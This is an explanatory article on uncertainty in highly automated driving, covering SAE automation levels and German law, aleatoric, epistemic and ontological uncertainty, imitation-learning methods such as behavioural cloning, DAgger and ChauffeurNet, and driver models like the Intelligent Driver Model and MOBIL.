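# Uncertainty in highly automated driving: going beyond training data and combining deep models with rules

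## The driving task and the kinds of uncertainty in it

In highly automated driving, a vehicle's hardware and software, together called an automated driving system, perform the whole driving task for at least part of a trip, and nobody on board has to watch the road. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, defines the task to include detecting and responding to objects and events as well as steering and controlling speed. Developers build much of the system from neural networks trained on recordings of traffic, and add traffic rules and safety formulas written by hand. Uncertainty is a central problem because neither the recordings nor the rules cover everything that can happen on a road, and there may be no attentive driver to handle what they miss.

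### Who drives at Levels 3 and 4

The usual scale for driving automation has six levels, from 0 to 5, and comes from SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Up to Level 2, the person drives with help from the system and has to watch the road the whole time. From Level 3 upward, the person is not driving while the feature is on, even if they are in the driver's seat, according to SAE's chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The levels describe the role each party has by design, not how well they perform it, so someone who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver.

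Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when the system cannot continue driving. A Level 3 system checks whether it is about to leave the conditions it can handle or whether part of it has failed. If so, it asks a person, who must be ready to take over, to do so with time to spare before it switches off. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* lists these duties in SAE's terms. A Level 4 system needs no such person because it can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, by itself. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service, quotes the definition in German law, a standstill in the safest place possible with the hazard lights on.

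A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its makers designed it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two examples, freeway traffic jams and a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The domains of Level 3 cars on sale have been small. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that, until a recent rise in the permitted speed, the German systems worked only in good weather, on approved motorways and at up to 60 km/h. Buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for these systems, which regularly switched themselves off. BMW and Mercedes-Benz announced in early 2026 that they would drop them.

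Under German law, a Level 3 driver may turn away from the traffic but must take back control without delay when the system issues a takeover request, or when it ought to be obvious that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. At Level 4, a "Technische Aufsicht" replaces the driver. This is a person outside the vehicle who can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre. Separately, the vehicle's keeper is liable for a crash regardless of fault, whether a person or a computer was steering, so S&P Global oversimplifies, at least for Germany, when it puts liability on the manufacturer from Level 3 upward.

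The meaning of "highly automated" has shifted. In older German usage it meant what SAE calls Level 3. *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, a report by Gasser, Arzt and colleagues for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute with definitions from September 2010, used "high automation" for a system that the driver need not monitor but must relieve on request, and that cannot reach a minimal risk condition from every starting point. It used "full automation" for a system that can. A later printed paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, likewise used "hoch-" for Level 3 and "voll-" for Level 4. SAE's 2021 edition instead calls Level 3 "conditional" and Level 4 "high". Both usages now appear within single documents. For example, the research service's paper translates Level 4 as "Hochautomatisierung" in its table, but uses "hochautomatisiert" for Level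 3 some pages later. In January 2026 the German government proposed replacing the old legal wording with plain "automated driving". SAE International's 2026 revision of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* also changed its short descriptions, and now describes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions in which no human has to drive to mitigate risk. In the broad sense, "highly automated" covers both levels, since the system drives at both.

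Both levels also depend on the system detecting its own limits. German law requires a Level 3 system to recognise when a human must drive, and a Level 4 system to recognise any system limit and stop when it reaches one. However, a system can react only to limits it can detect.

### A junction with dark signals

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and is 80 metres from a junction where a power failure has left the traffic signals dark, as robotaxis encountered in the San Francisco outage. Braking gently, at 3 m/s², the car needs about 32 metres to stop. To stop comfortably at the line, it must start braking within about three and a half seconds.

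The classical design divides the driving task into four stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of the objects around the car. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, describe a typical entry: a three-dimensional box with a position, heading, width, height and length, and a class such as pedestrian, bicycle or car. At a junction, the list also needs the state of the signals. Here the lamps are off, and the output depends on which states the developers provided. It might be "off", "unknown", a low-confidence "red", or no signal at all.

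Prediction adds possible futures to the list. For a car coming from the left, it might give the planner two paths over the next few seconds, one in which the car stops and one in which it drives through, each with a probability. The planner then chooses a trajectory, which is a path together with the speed at each point. For example, the automated vehicle might slow down, stop at the line, and edge forward when the crossing traffic leaves a gap. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second.

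This design is weakest at the handovers between blocks. If perception misses a traffic signal, the planner assumes the junction has none and may select a trajectory straight across at 50 km/h. No later block restores the missing information. Aravantinos and Schlicht therefore want every block to pass on a probability distribution over results, not just its single best result.

An end-to-end network replaces all or most of the chain and turns sensor data into a trajectory or driving commands. Its developers train all of it together, so they do not have to decide in advance which facts about the scene the planner will need. Unlit street lamps and hesitant drivers can influence the trajectory even though nobody defined a category for either. However, the network may not produce a readable line such as "signal: off" for an engineer to inspect or a traffic rule to refer to, and a wrong trajectory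 is harder to trace to its cause. Many designs fall in between, with joint training and a readable list of objects. In any of these designs, as Aravantinos and Schlicht insist, safety is a property of the whole vehicle, and it makes no sense to ask whether a neural network is safe by itself.

### Three kinds of uncertainty and four responses

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, a 2020 conference paper from the car supplier Bosch, Gansch and Adee treat uncertainty as a shortcoming of models, including developers' mental models. They divide it into three kinds and illustrate all three with a camera and a classifier whose developers expected it to encounter only cars and pedestrians.

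Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or noise in the sensors, and more training data does not remove it. In the example, the next object to come round the corner is a car with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with probability 0.3 and something else with probability 0.1. Even someone who knew these probabilities exactly would not know which it will be.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, and suitable data can reduce it. The developers in the example know that their classifier labels a car as "car" with a probability of at least 0.9 and as "pedestrian" with a probability of at least 0.005. They have not tested enough to know how a further 0.05 is split between the two labels. The true probability that the classifier labels a car as "pedestrian" could therefore be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.055. More test images would narrow this range.

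Ontological uncertainty arises when the model has no category or variable for what is happening. In the example, it is represented by the 0.1 probability that an object is neither a car nor a pedestrian. In Gansch and Adee's figures, such an object produces the output "none" with probability 0.7, against 0.045 for a car or a pedestrian. Weighting these by how often each kind of object appears gives 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for unknown objects and 0.9 × 0.045 ≈ 0.04 for cars and pedestrians, so nearly two in three "none" outputs come from objects of a kind the developers left out. (Their printed row for unknown objects adds up to only 0.9; putting the missing tenth under "none" raises the share from 63% to 66%.) This result depends on the 0.1, which the analysts entered because they believed that other objects exist and which cannot be estimated from data about cars and pedestrians.

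All three kinds of uncertainty are present at the dark junction. Uncertainty about whether the driver on the left will wait or go is aleatoric. If the signal detector has an "off" state but was trained on only a handful of examples of it, the uncertainty about its output is epistemic. If the detector has only red, amber and green states, the uncertainty is ontological, and training on more pictures of working signals will not help. Gansch and Adee admit that the kinds are not sharply separated, and their rule of thumb is to ask whether the model is inaccurate (epistemic) or incorrect (ontological). Aleatoric uncertainty is also irreducible only for a given model. When a van hides a pedestrian from one camera, a model using that camera can only estimate the probability that someone is there, but a camera a few metres to the side can capture the pedestrian clearly.

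For responses the paper borrows four headings from the older engineering of faults:

- Prevention keeps the uncertainty from arising, with a simpler architecture or a smaller operational design domain. An operator could keep cars out of districts without power.
- Removal finds and fixes gaps, by safety analysis during design and by observing vehicles in the field afterwards. Adding an "off" state to the signal detector is removal.
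- Tolerance means that the vehicle copes with the uncertainty while driving, for instance through sensors with overlapping fields of view, or components that report when their own output is doubtful.
- Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty remains and how often it will matter, which a company needs to know before it decides on a release.

Gansch and Adee would start with prevention, since it makes the other measures unnecessary wherever it works. They do not expect prevention and removal to be enough on open roads, so the vehicle also needs some tolerance. But tolerance does little against ontological uncertainty, because developers can only design for what they know. For ontological uncertainty they put more trust in removal during use, although some vehicle has to meet the new situation before anyone can learn from it.

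### Rare situations and unknown hazards

Training adjusts a network to make its average error over the recorded situations small. If p(x) is how often a situation x occurs in the recordings and q(x) is how often it occurs in use, this average is the sum of p(x) × error(x) over all situations, while the average error in use is the sum of q(x) × error(x). A difference between p and q is called a distribution shift. Common causes include weather, light and dirt on the sensors, all of which *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben, 2022) lists among the conditions a network should withstand. An input unlike those in the training data is called out of distribution. Where p(x) is zero, training does not directly reduce the error. The network's output may still be good, because networks do generalise, but a low average error on the recordings is no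 evidence that it is.

Recording more driving helps less than one might hope, because there are many kinds of rare situation. As an invented example, if there were 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 million kilometres on average, a car would meet one of them about every 1,000 kilometres. If a fleet recorded 10 million kilometres and the situations occurred independently at random, each kind would have a chance of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of being missing from the recordings. About 3,700 kinds would then be missing, and a car in use would meet one of those about every 2,700 kilometres. Ten times as much recording would capture nearly all the kinds in this example, but only because they are equally common. Some real situations occur once in a billion kilometres and others are rarer still, which is why engineers speak of a long tail. Gansch and Adee attribute the difficulty of validating automated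 vehicles against this long tail mainly to ontological uncertainty.

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for road vehicles, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. In the dark junction, nothing on the car is broken. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards of that sort, in which every part works as built but the function is still not good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. Engineers can list a known hazardous scenario, reproduce it, change the system and test again. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios by driving, running varied simulations and watching vehicles in service, and they can argue only that few are left. Work under the standard aims to shrink both groups, partly by turning unknown hazards into known ones.

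"Known" here means known to the developers, not to the network. Traffic engineers are familiar with dark signals, and Californian law requires drivers to stop at them and go on when it is safe, but a network's training data may contain hardly any examples. A written rule such as "stop if the signals are off" could help, but it has no effect when the perception system detects no signals. It also gives no guidance when a police officer waves the car through the junction, unless the rule's author planned for that. Some cases are neither covered by the training data nor foreseen by the author of a rule. An automated driving system still has to act in those cases within a few seconds, often without any sign that the case is new.

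## Learning to drive from recordings of people

Imitation learning trains a network to drive like the people in recordings. The network learns a driving policy, the function that maps what a vehicle observes to what it does next. Nobody has to write down what good driving is, and any fleet with human drivers and sensors can supply the data. But when the network itself drives, its errors take the car into situations that hardly occur in the recordings.

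### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats driving as a prediction task. The data are N pairs of a state sᵢ and an action aᵢ. The state holds what the vehicle observed at one moment, such as camera images or a plan view of the surrounding traffic, together with its own speed and its route. The action is what the human did then, either as steering, throttle and brake commands or as the path the car took over the next few seconds. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the loss that training minimises:

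L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here π_θ is the policy, θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and ℓ measures how far the network's action is from the human's. If ℓ is the squared difference in degrees, it is 1 for a steering error of 1° and 16 for an error of 4°. Training adjusts the weights until the average of ℓ over all pairs is small.

The choice of loss ℓ affects what the network learns. Suppose half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right. The squared error is lowest for the average of the two, which steers straight at the obstacle. A network that assigns a probability to each action on a list can represent the two options separately. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), from the robotaxi company Waymo, uses a list of 217 actions for its cloned policy, combining 31 steering values with 7 accelerations. The recordings contained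 only the states of the human-driven car, so the researchers calculated which actions would have moved a simple model of the car in the same way.

*A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) traces learning to drive from recordings of people back to ALVINN, a three-layer network from the late 1980s that followed roads using camera images. Some later networks also received a navigation command such as "turn left", because the same view of a junction is compatible with several actions. All of these networks learn to approximate what people tend to do in the recorded states. The loss treats every recorded action as correct and does not include the action's purpose or consequences.

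### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy steers slightly too far left, so the car drifts 5 cm towards the lane marking each second. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 80 cm of room on each side, so it reaches the marking after 16 seconds. A human driver would have corrected the drift long before that, so the recordings contain few views from a car 60 cm off centre and few examples of how to steer back from there. The policy is therefore likely to get worse just when the car most needs correcting. Because the policy's steering affects which situations the car meets, these can differ from the situations in the recordings. Researchers call this form of distribution shift covariate shift.

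Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let a drive consist of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the human's in the states the human visited. If J(π) is the expected total cost when the policy drives and J(π*) the cost when the human does, then

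J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The bound T²ε has two factors of T because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and a first mistake can spoil up to T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy takes an average of at most 100² × 0.001 = 10 extra wrong steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be at most Tε = 0.1. At five decisions a second, 100 steps last 20 seconds, so a policy that agrees with the human 99.9% of the time could still do the wrong thing for an average of two of those seconds. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises these limits to 40 and 0.2 steps.

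The bound describes a plausible worst case. By direct calculation, a car that never recovers from its first mistake takes 4.9 bad steps in 100 on average. On a straight, empty road, a cloned policy may well correct small errors by itself, and the number of bad steps then grows much more slowly.

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that can grow linearly with T, J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches. This rate cannot be measured from recordings of human driving. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the example gives 0.1 again. If the car has drifted 20 cm, u is small because a human can correct the drift within a second or two. But u can be as large as T if the car has pulled out in front of a lorry, which nobody can correct, and the bound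 then grows with the square of T again. Methods that reduce compounding errors are therefore most promising for mistakes a driver can recover from.

### Causal confusion

A network can also predict the human's action from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two cloned policies that have the same architecture. Policy A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Policy B receives the same image with the dashboard masked, so it has to learn to respond to pedestrians. If a driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten images a second, the light is on in about 29 of the 30 images, all but the first, so policy A can achieve a very low loss by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, however, policy A does not brake when it approaches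 a pedestrian, because nobody has braked yet and the light is off.

The light and the braking go together in the recordings because the same hazard causes both. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as a hidden confounder, a common cause that the model does not include. An ordinary validation test does not reveal the problem because the correlation also holds in recordings set aside for testing. The correlation breaks down only when the policy is driving, because the policy then determines whether the light is on.

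Masking the dashboard does not remove the problem, because a car's recent positions also show whether it was braking a moment ago. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, in which the policy learns to repeat the previous action because it predicts the next one well. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in the video game Pong by displaying the previous action as a number in the corner of the screen. With the number visible, the policy had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when it played.

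To fix this, they first train one network with randomly chosen parts of its input hidden, so that it contains a policy for every possible subset of cues. Ten cues give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. They then find the right subset, either by asking the expert about states in which the policies disagree most or by letting the policies act and comparing their rewards. The copycat paper objects that the tests used simplified environments with a misleading cue added on purpose, and that the method needs access to the environment. Its own method can work from recordings alone because it assumes that the previous action is the misleading cue. More recent remedies include *GABRIL* (2025), which uses data on where people look to steer training away from misleading cues.

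### Labels for the policy's own mistakes

If the recordings lack the states that a policy drifts into, one can collect data there. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed for this:

1. Record an expert driving and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
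4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

When the policy drifts 60 cm to the left, the expert labels that state "steer right", which gives the next policy an example of how to recover. The expert can make some of the decisions in early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with states that later policies will never reach. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the extra cost of the best policy is at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest average error that any policy of the chosen kind can achieve on the collected states. Extra rounds do not help if the network is too simple to reproduce the expert's driving.

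One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A linear controller received an image of 25 by 19 pixels and set the steering five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. Plain behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps by the human, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it never demonstrated how to get away from one.

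On a public road, step 2 means letting an unfinished policy make mistakes in traffic. de Haan and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a learner gets into. Labelling recordings afterwards is safer, but the labeller cannot feel how the car responds to the steering angle they choose. Asking an expert repeatedly is also expensive, especially over long drives. Zhu and Zhao describe SafeDAgger, which asks the expert less often by using an additional model to predict when the policy is about to go wrong. Another method, DART, disturbs the expert's driving during recording so that the recordings include corrections.

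### Synthetic mistakes

Waymo obtained examples of recovery for its 2018 network, ChauffeurNet, without having anyone drive badly. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) had 30 million recorded examples, equivalent to about 60 days of continuous driving. A separate perception system gave the network a plan view with the road, the route, the signals and a box for each road user, so it did not have to interpret camera images. A separate controller followed the trajectory the network produced. Even so, pure imitation was not enough. For example, on a narrow street with a vehicle parked at the side, the car got stuck behind the vehicle or hit it when it could have edged past.

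To create mistakes, the researchers took a recorded trajectory, kept its start and end, and shifted the point in the middle by up to half a metre in each direction. They also turned the car's heading at that point by up to 60° and fitted a smooth path through the three points. The second half of the path shows how to return to the original course. They discarded paths with curves too sharp to drive, and gave the altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve. The plan view made this practical, since moving a box in a drawing is much easier than generating camera images from a different position.

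Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles. The authors kept these on purpose, because the recordings contained no collisions and gave the network little reason to avoid them. An additional loss penalises overlap between the predicted position of the car and the other road users:

L_collision = (1/WH) × Σ B(x, y) × Obj(x, y)

The sum runs over all pixels of a plan view W pixels wide and H pixels high. B(x, y) is the probability that the car will cover a pixel, and Obj(x, y) is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. A pixel that the car covers with probability 0.8 adds 0.8 to the sum if a cyclist is there, and nothing if the pixel is free. The collision loss makes explicit that collisions are bad, which is only implicit in imitation. Further losses penalise other undesirable events and encourage progress.

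Bansal and colleagues also addressed the copycat problem. A network that receives the car's past positions can learn to stop at a stop sign only when those positions show that the car is already slowing down. It then never stops when it drives by itself. They therefore removed the past positions from half the training examples, which forced the network to use the stop sign.

The final network handled complex situations in simulation and, according to Waymo (2018), was reliable enough to drive a real car at the company's private test facility. The method changes the path of one car but keeps the other road users in the example on their recorded paths, so it does not show how a driver in the next lane would have reacted. Waymo expected that highly interactive manoeuvres such as merging might need reinforcement learning with simulated human drivers.

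### Training in simulation, with and without a reward

In closed-loop training, the policy drives in a simulator while it is still learning. Each action determines what it observes next, so the policy encounters the consequences of drifting during training. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a policy this way without a written definition of good driving. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's driving from human driving, and the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. The discriminator compares both the states the policy reaches and the actions it takes there, so it can identify a car near the lane marking as unlike human driving even if the next steering command is plausible. Rahmani and colleagues report that an early highway study found that this method produced more realistic lane-keeping and car-following than behavioural cloning, especially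 over longer periods. They also warn that the training is unstable.

Even this kind of imitation has no explicit penalty for a collision. Lu and colleagues therefore combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. Their method, BC-SAC, looks for the policy that maximises

E[Q(s, a) + H] + λ × E[log π(a|s)]

Q(s, a) is a learned estimate of the total future reward after action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. H keeps the policy trying varied actions. The part after λ is behavioural cloning, which is high when the policy assigns a high probability to what the human did, and λ sets its weight. The reward and the recorded human actions both affect training in states that the recordings cover, but elsewhere the policy has no human action to copy and learns mainly from the reward.

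The reward covers only safety. It is zero while the car is at least 1 m from other road users and falls linearly below that, so a gap of 40 cm gives a reward of −0.6. A similar term penalises driving within a metre of the road edge or beyond it, with a maximum penalty of 2. Everything else that makes driving normal, such as smooth steering and keeping up with traffic, is left to the imitation part.

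The training and test data were ten-second segments from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. A separate model ranked the segments by how likely another Waymo planner was to have a collision or near miss in them. The table shows the results after training on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is any collision or departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver's.

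| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.06% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.57% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.05% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.63% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 55% less often than behavioural cloning. The test had about 1,200 such segments, which works out to about 31 failures for BC-SAC, 51 for closed-loop imitation and 69 for behavioural cloning. Over all segments, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than BC-SAC and covered more distance, although the results of repeated training runs overlap. BC-SAC's shorter distance is unsurprising because the main experiments did not reward progress. In a further test, a small reward for progress made the car cover considerably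 more distance without failing much more often.

The simulator was also limited because other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. Among 40 failures of each policy, BC-SAC had 2 departures from the road and 8 glancing collisions, compared with 8 and 16 for closed-loop imitation. But in 15 of BC-SAC's failures, compared with 6 for imitation, a replayed road user ran into the car after it had deviated from the recorded drive. A real driver might have braked in some of these cases. In others, the car may have slowed down for no good reason and a real driver would have hit it too. These cases can't be told apart with replayed traffic, which is one reason to use learned dynamics models and self-play, in which simulated cars learn by driving among one another.

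### What more recordings bring

The T²ε bound suggests how hard it is to collect enough data to make ε so small that all this matters less. To double the length of a drive without raising the bound, a developer has to cut ε to a quarter. If ε were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings, for example, that would take 16 times as many recordings. Under the linear bound, the developer would only have to halve ε, which would take four times as many.

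The Waymo experiments also show that the choice of recordings can matter more than their number. Lu and colleagues trained behavioural cloning on 6.4 million ordinary segments, and it failed in 9.74% of the hardest test segments and 4.35% of all test segments. Training on 400,000 difficult segments lowered these figures to 5.79% and 3.64%. But with only the hardest 1%, or 40,000 segments, failures over all test segments rose to 6.85%. Cloning needs many examples of normal driving because it can learn normal driving only from examples. The small training set hurt BC-SAC much less, and it failed in 3.38% of all test segments.

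Developers can also produce the difficult examples themselves. *Good Data Is All Imitation Learning Needs* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) searches for the smallest change to a scene that would alter the expert's decision, such as adding a pedestrian between two parked cars. It then adds the changed scenes to the training data, labelled with the expert's response. The resulting policy scored 84.2% in the driving simulator CARLA, 15 percentage points above the previous best. However, the expert was a rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulated scene, and it could label any number of scenes, which human drivers cannot do. Human examples are easier to obtain from the surrounding traffic, and *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) uses these in addition to those from the recording car.

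By 2026, imitation had become a standard way to train driving policies. Rahmani and colleagues report that it performs well on large datasets, but they list covariate shift, causal confusion and poor coverage of rare cases among its unsolved problems. A policy may match the statistics of recorded driving but still respond implausibly when the scene changes.

### Open-loop error and closed-loop driving

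An open-loop test compares a policy's outputs with a recording, while a closed-loop test lets the policy drive, so its actions affect what it encounters next. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but a good open-loop score is weak evidence of good closed-loop driving. De Haan and colleagues reproduce a case from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies in the realistic video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, only one of which received the car's past positions.

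| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with the lower error drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had more collisions, though the collision counts varied widely and would be weak evidence on their own.

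This can happen because an open-loop test starts each prediction from where the human was. The policy that drifts 5 cm a second is only 5 cm off after one second, when the test puts it back in the middle of the lane. If it drove for 20 seconds without correcting itself, it would be a metre off. The test also averages over many moments, few of which matter much. The policy that relies on the brake light is right in 29 images out of 30 and wrong in the one where braking has to begin.

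Distance from the recorded path is also a poor measure of danger. A deviation of half a metre towards a cyclist counts the same as one of half a metre away. If the human passed an obstacle on the left, a policy that passes it safely on the right is assigned a large error. Networks trained to forecast traffic have a related problem. Rahmani and colleagues explain that such a network becomes an imitation policy as soon as a car follows its forecasts and gets a new one at each step, but that its training did not prepare it for its own errors.

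The same survey lists two limitations of current end-to-end planners: the open-loop gap and a bias towards "ego status", the car's own speed and motion. A planner can score well by predicting that the car will keep its current speed and direction, since in most recordings it does. Later sections report closed-loop results where available.

### Where people rarely went or drove badly

At the junction with dark signals, a network trained by imitation has hardly any examples to copy, and the way its input is drawn can make this worse. In ChauffeurNet's plan view, Bansal and colleagues drew lanes with a red signal in the brightest grey, and used the same darker grey for lanes whose signal was green or unknown. If the perception system reported a dark signal as "unknown", the network would receive the same image as for a green light, and people in its training data mostly drive on at green.

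DAgger and closed-loop training can expose a policy to states missing from the recordings, but someone still has to supply the right action or a reward. Crashes and near misses are especially rare in recordings of competent drivers. When they do occur, the driver's reaction may be a poor example, since people often brake too late or steer the wrong way.

A separate problem is that recordings of ordinary traffic contain plenty of bad driving, which the policy learns to copy. If 30% of the recorded drivers roll through a certain stop sign, a policy that reproduces human behaviour exactly rolls through it 30% of the time. Both bounds above start from J(π*), the cost of the human's driving, so an ε of zero guarantees only that the policy is as good as the people in the recordings. Developers can remove the bad examples, but to do so they need a definition of bad driving, which imitation was supposed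 to make unnecessary.

Recordings of even good drivers include human limits, such as slow reactions. A driver who sees a child run into the road may take a second to press the brake, and at 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres in that time. For that whole second, the recording shows a visible child and no braking. A policy that copies the recording faithfully has the same delay, although the computer could have started braking almost at once.

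## Models of how people drive

Developers and regulators use models of human drivers to predict what other road users will do and to set a standard for automated driving systems. Predictions are used in vehicles, to plan around other road users, and in simulators, to make traffic react. To set a standard, developers or regulators work out what a good driver would have done in a situation and compare the automated system with that. A model that suits one use may not suit the other. For example, a model used for prediction should account for drivers who are looking at their phones, but a standard should exclude them.

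### The Intelligent Driver Model

A vehicle cannot observe what other drivers intend, so it has to infer their next moves from how they are moving now. The simplest models do this with a formula. One of the most widely used is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, use to calculate how a car accelerates or brakes behind the car in front:

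acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car in front and Δv the speed at which that gap closes. The desired gap s\* consists of a minimum gap s₀, the distance the car covers in a time gap T, and an extra margin for approaching a slower car. The maximum acceleration is a, the comfortable braking rate is b, and the exponent δ determines how the acceleration decreases as the car approaches v₀.

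Take a car at 20 m/s whose driver would like to do 30 m/s. It is 40 m behind another car and closing at 5 m/s. With s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1.5 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and δ = 4, the desired gap is

s\* = 2 + 20 × 1.5 + (20 × 5) / (2√3) ≈ 2 + 30 + 28.9 = 60.9 m

and the acceleration is

1.5 × [1 − (20/30)⁴ − (60.9/40)²] ≈ 1.5 × (1 − 0.20 − 2.32) ≈ −2.3 m/s²

The car therefore brakes slightly harder than the comfortable rate. If both cars were driving at 20 m/s, the desired gap would be only 32 m and the car would accelerate at about 0.2 m/s². On an empty road it would accelerate at 1.2 m/s².

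Treiber and his co-authors call the model collision-free because it brakes disproportionately hard in an emergency. With the same parameters, a car that comes upon a stationary obstacle 100 m ahead brakes at about 2.1 m/s², close to the constant 2 m/s² that would just stop it in time. At 50 m, a constant 4 m/s² would be enough, but the formula gives 11.8 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver even on a dry road. Because the simulated car has no reaction time and can brake without limit, its avoiding the obstacle is not evidence that a human driver would.

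The model's purpose was to explain traffic jams. Treiber and colleagues simulated stretches of German motorway up to 13 km long, using measured traffic only at the two ends, and reproduced the kinds of congestion that detectors in between had recorded. They represented bottlenecks by varying a single parameter, the time gap. A model can reproduce the shape of a jam without representing each driver accurately, and Rahmani and colleagues conclude that such models capture traffic as a whole but are less able to reproduce how much individual drivers vary. Common simulators still use cars that follow simple rules or replay recordings.

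### Lane changes

In the Intelligent Driver Model, every car stays in its lane. A second model, MOBIL ("minimising overall braking induced by lane changes"), determines when a car should change lanes. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* expresses both the benefit and the risk of a lane change as accelerations, which a car-following model can calculate.

A lane change has to meet two conditions, which Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, set out with typical values. It must not force the new follower, the car that would end up behind, to brake harder than a safe limit, typically 4 m/s². It must also bring enough of an advantage:

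own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) ≥ threshold

Each gain is a car's acceleration with the lane change minus its acceleration without it. The threshold, typically 0.1 m/s², prevents lane changes that have almost no benefit. The politeness factor p sets how much weight the other two drivers' gains receive. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) calls positive values of p altruistic, zero egoistic and negative values aggressive. It also uses a version with a lane bias, for roads where drivers should favour one side.

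Suppose a driver would gain 0.5 m/s² by changing lanes, the new follower would lose 1.5 and the old follower would gain 0.3. With p = 0, the sum is 0.5 and the driver changes lanes. With p = 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.1, and the driver stays in the lane.

Researchers often take the values of p and the threshold from the literature because lane changes are too rare in recordings to estimate them well. The highD dataset, recorded by drones above German motorways, contains more than 16 hours of traffic but only about 5,600 lane changes filmed from start to finish. Jiang and colleagues chose not to fit MOBIL to so few examples, especially since any error in the car-following model would carry over into the estimate.

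### Predicting several futures

For a given situation and set of parameters, each of the two formulas gives a single answer. But a car approaching a motorway exit may leave or carry on, and averaging these two possibilities fails, as it does in behavioural cloning. Learned predictors therefore often produce several trajectories, each with a probability.

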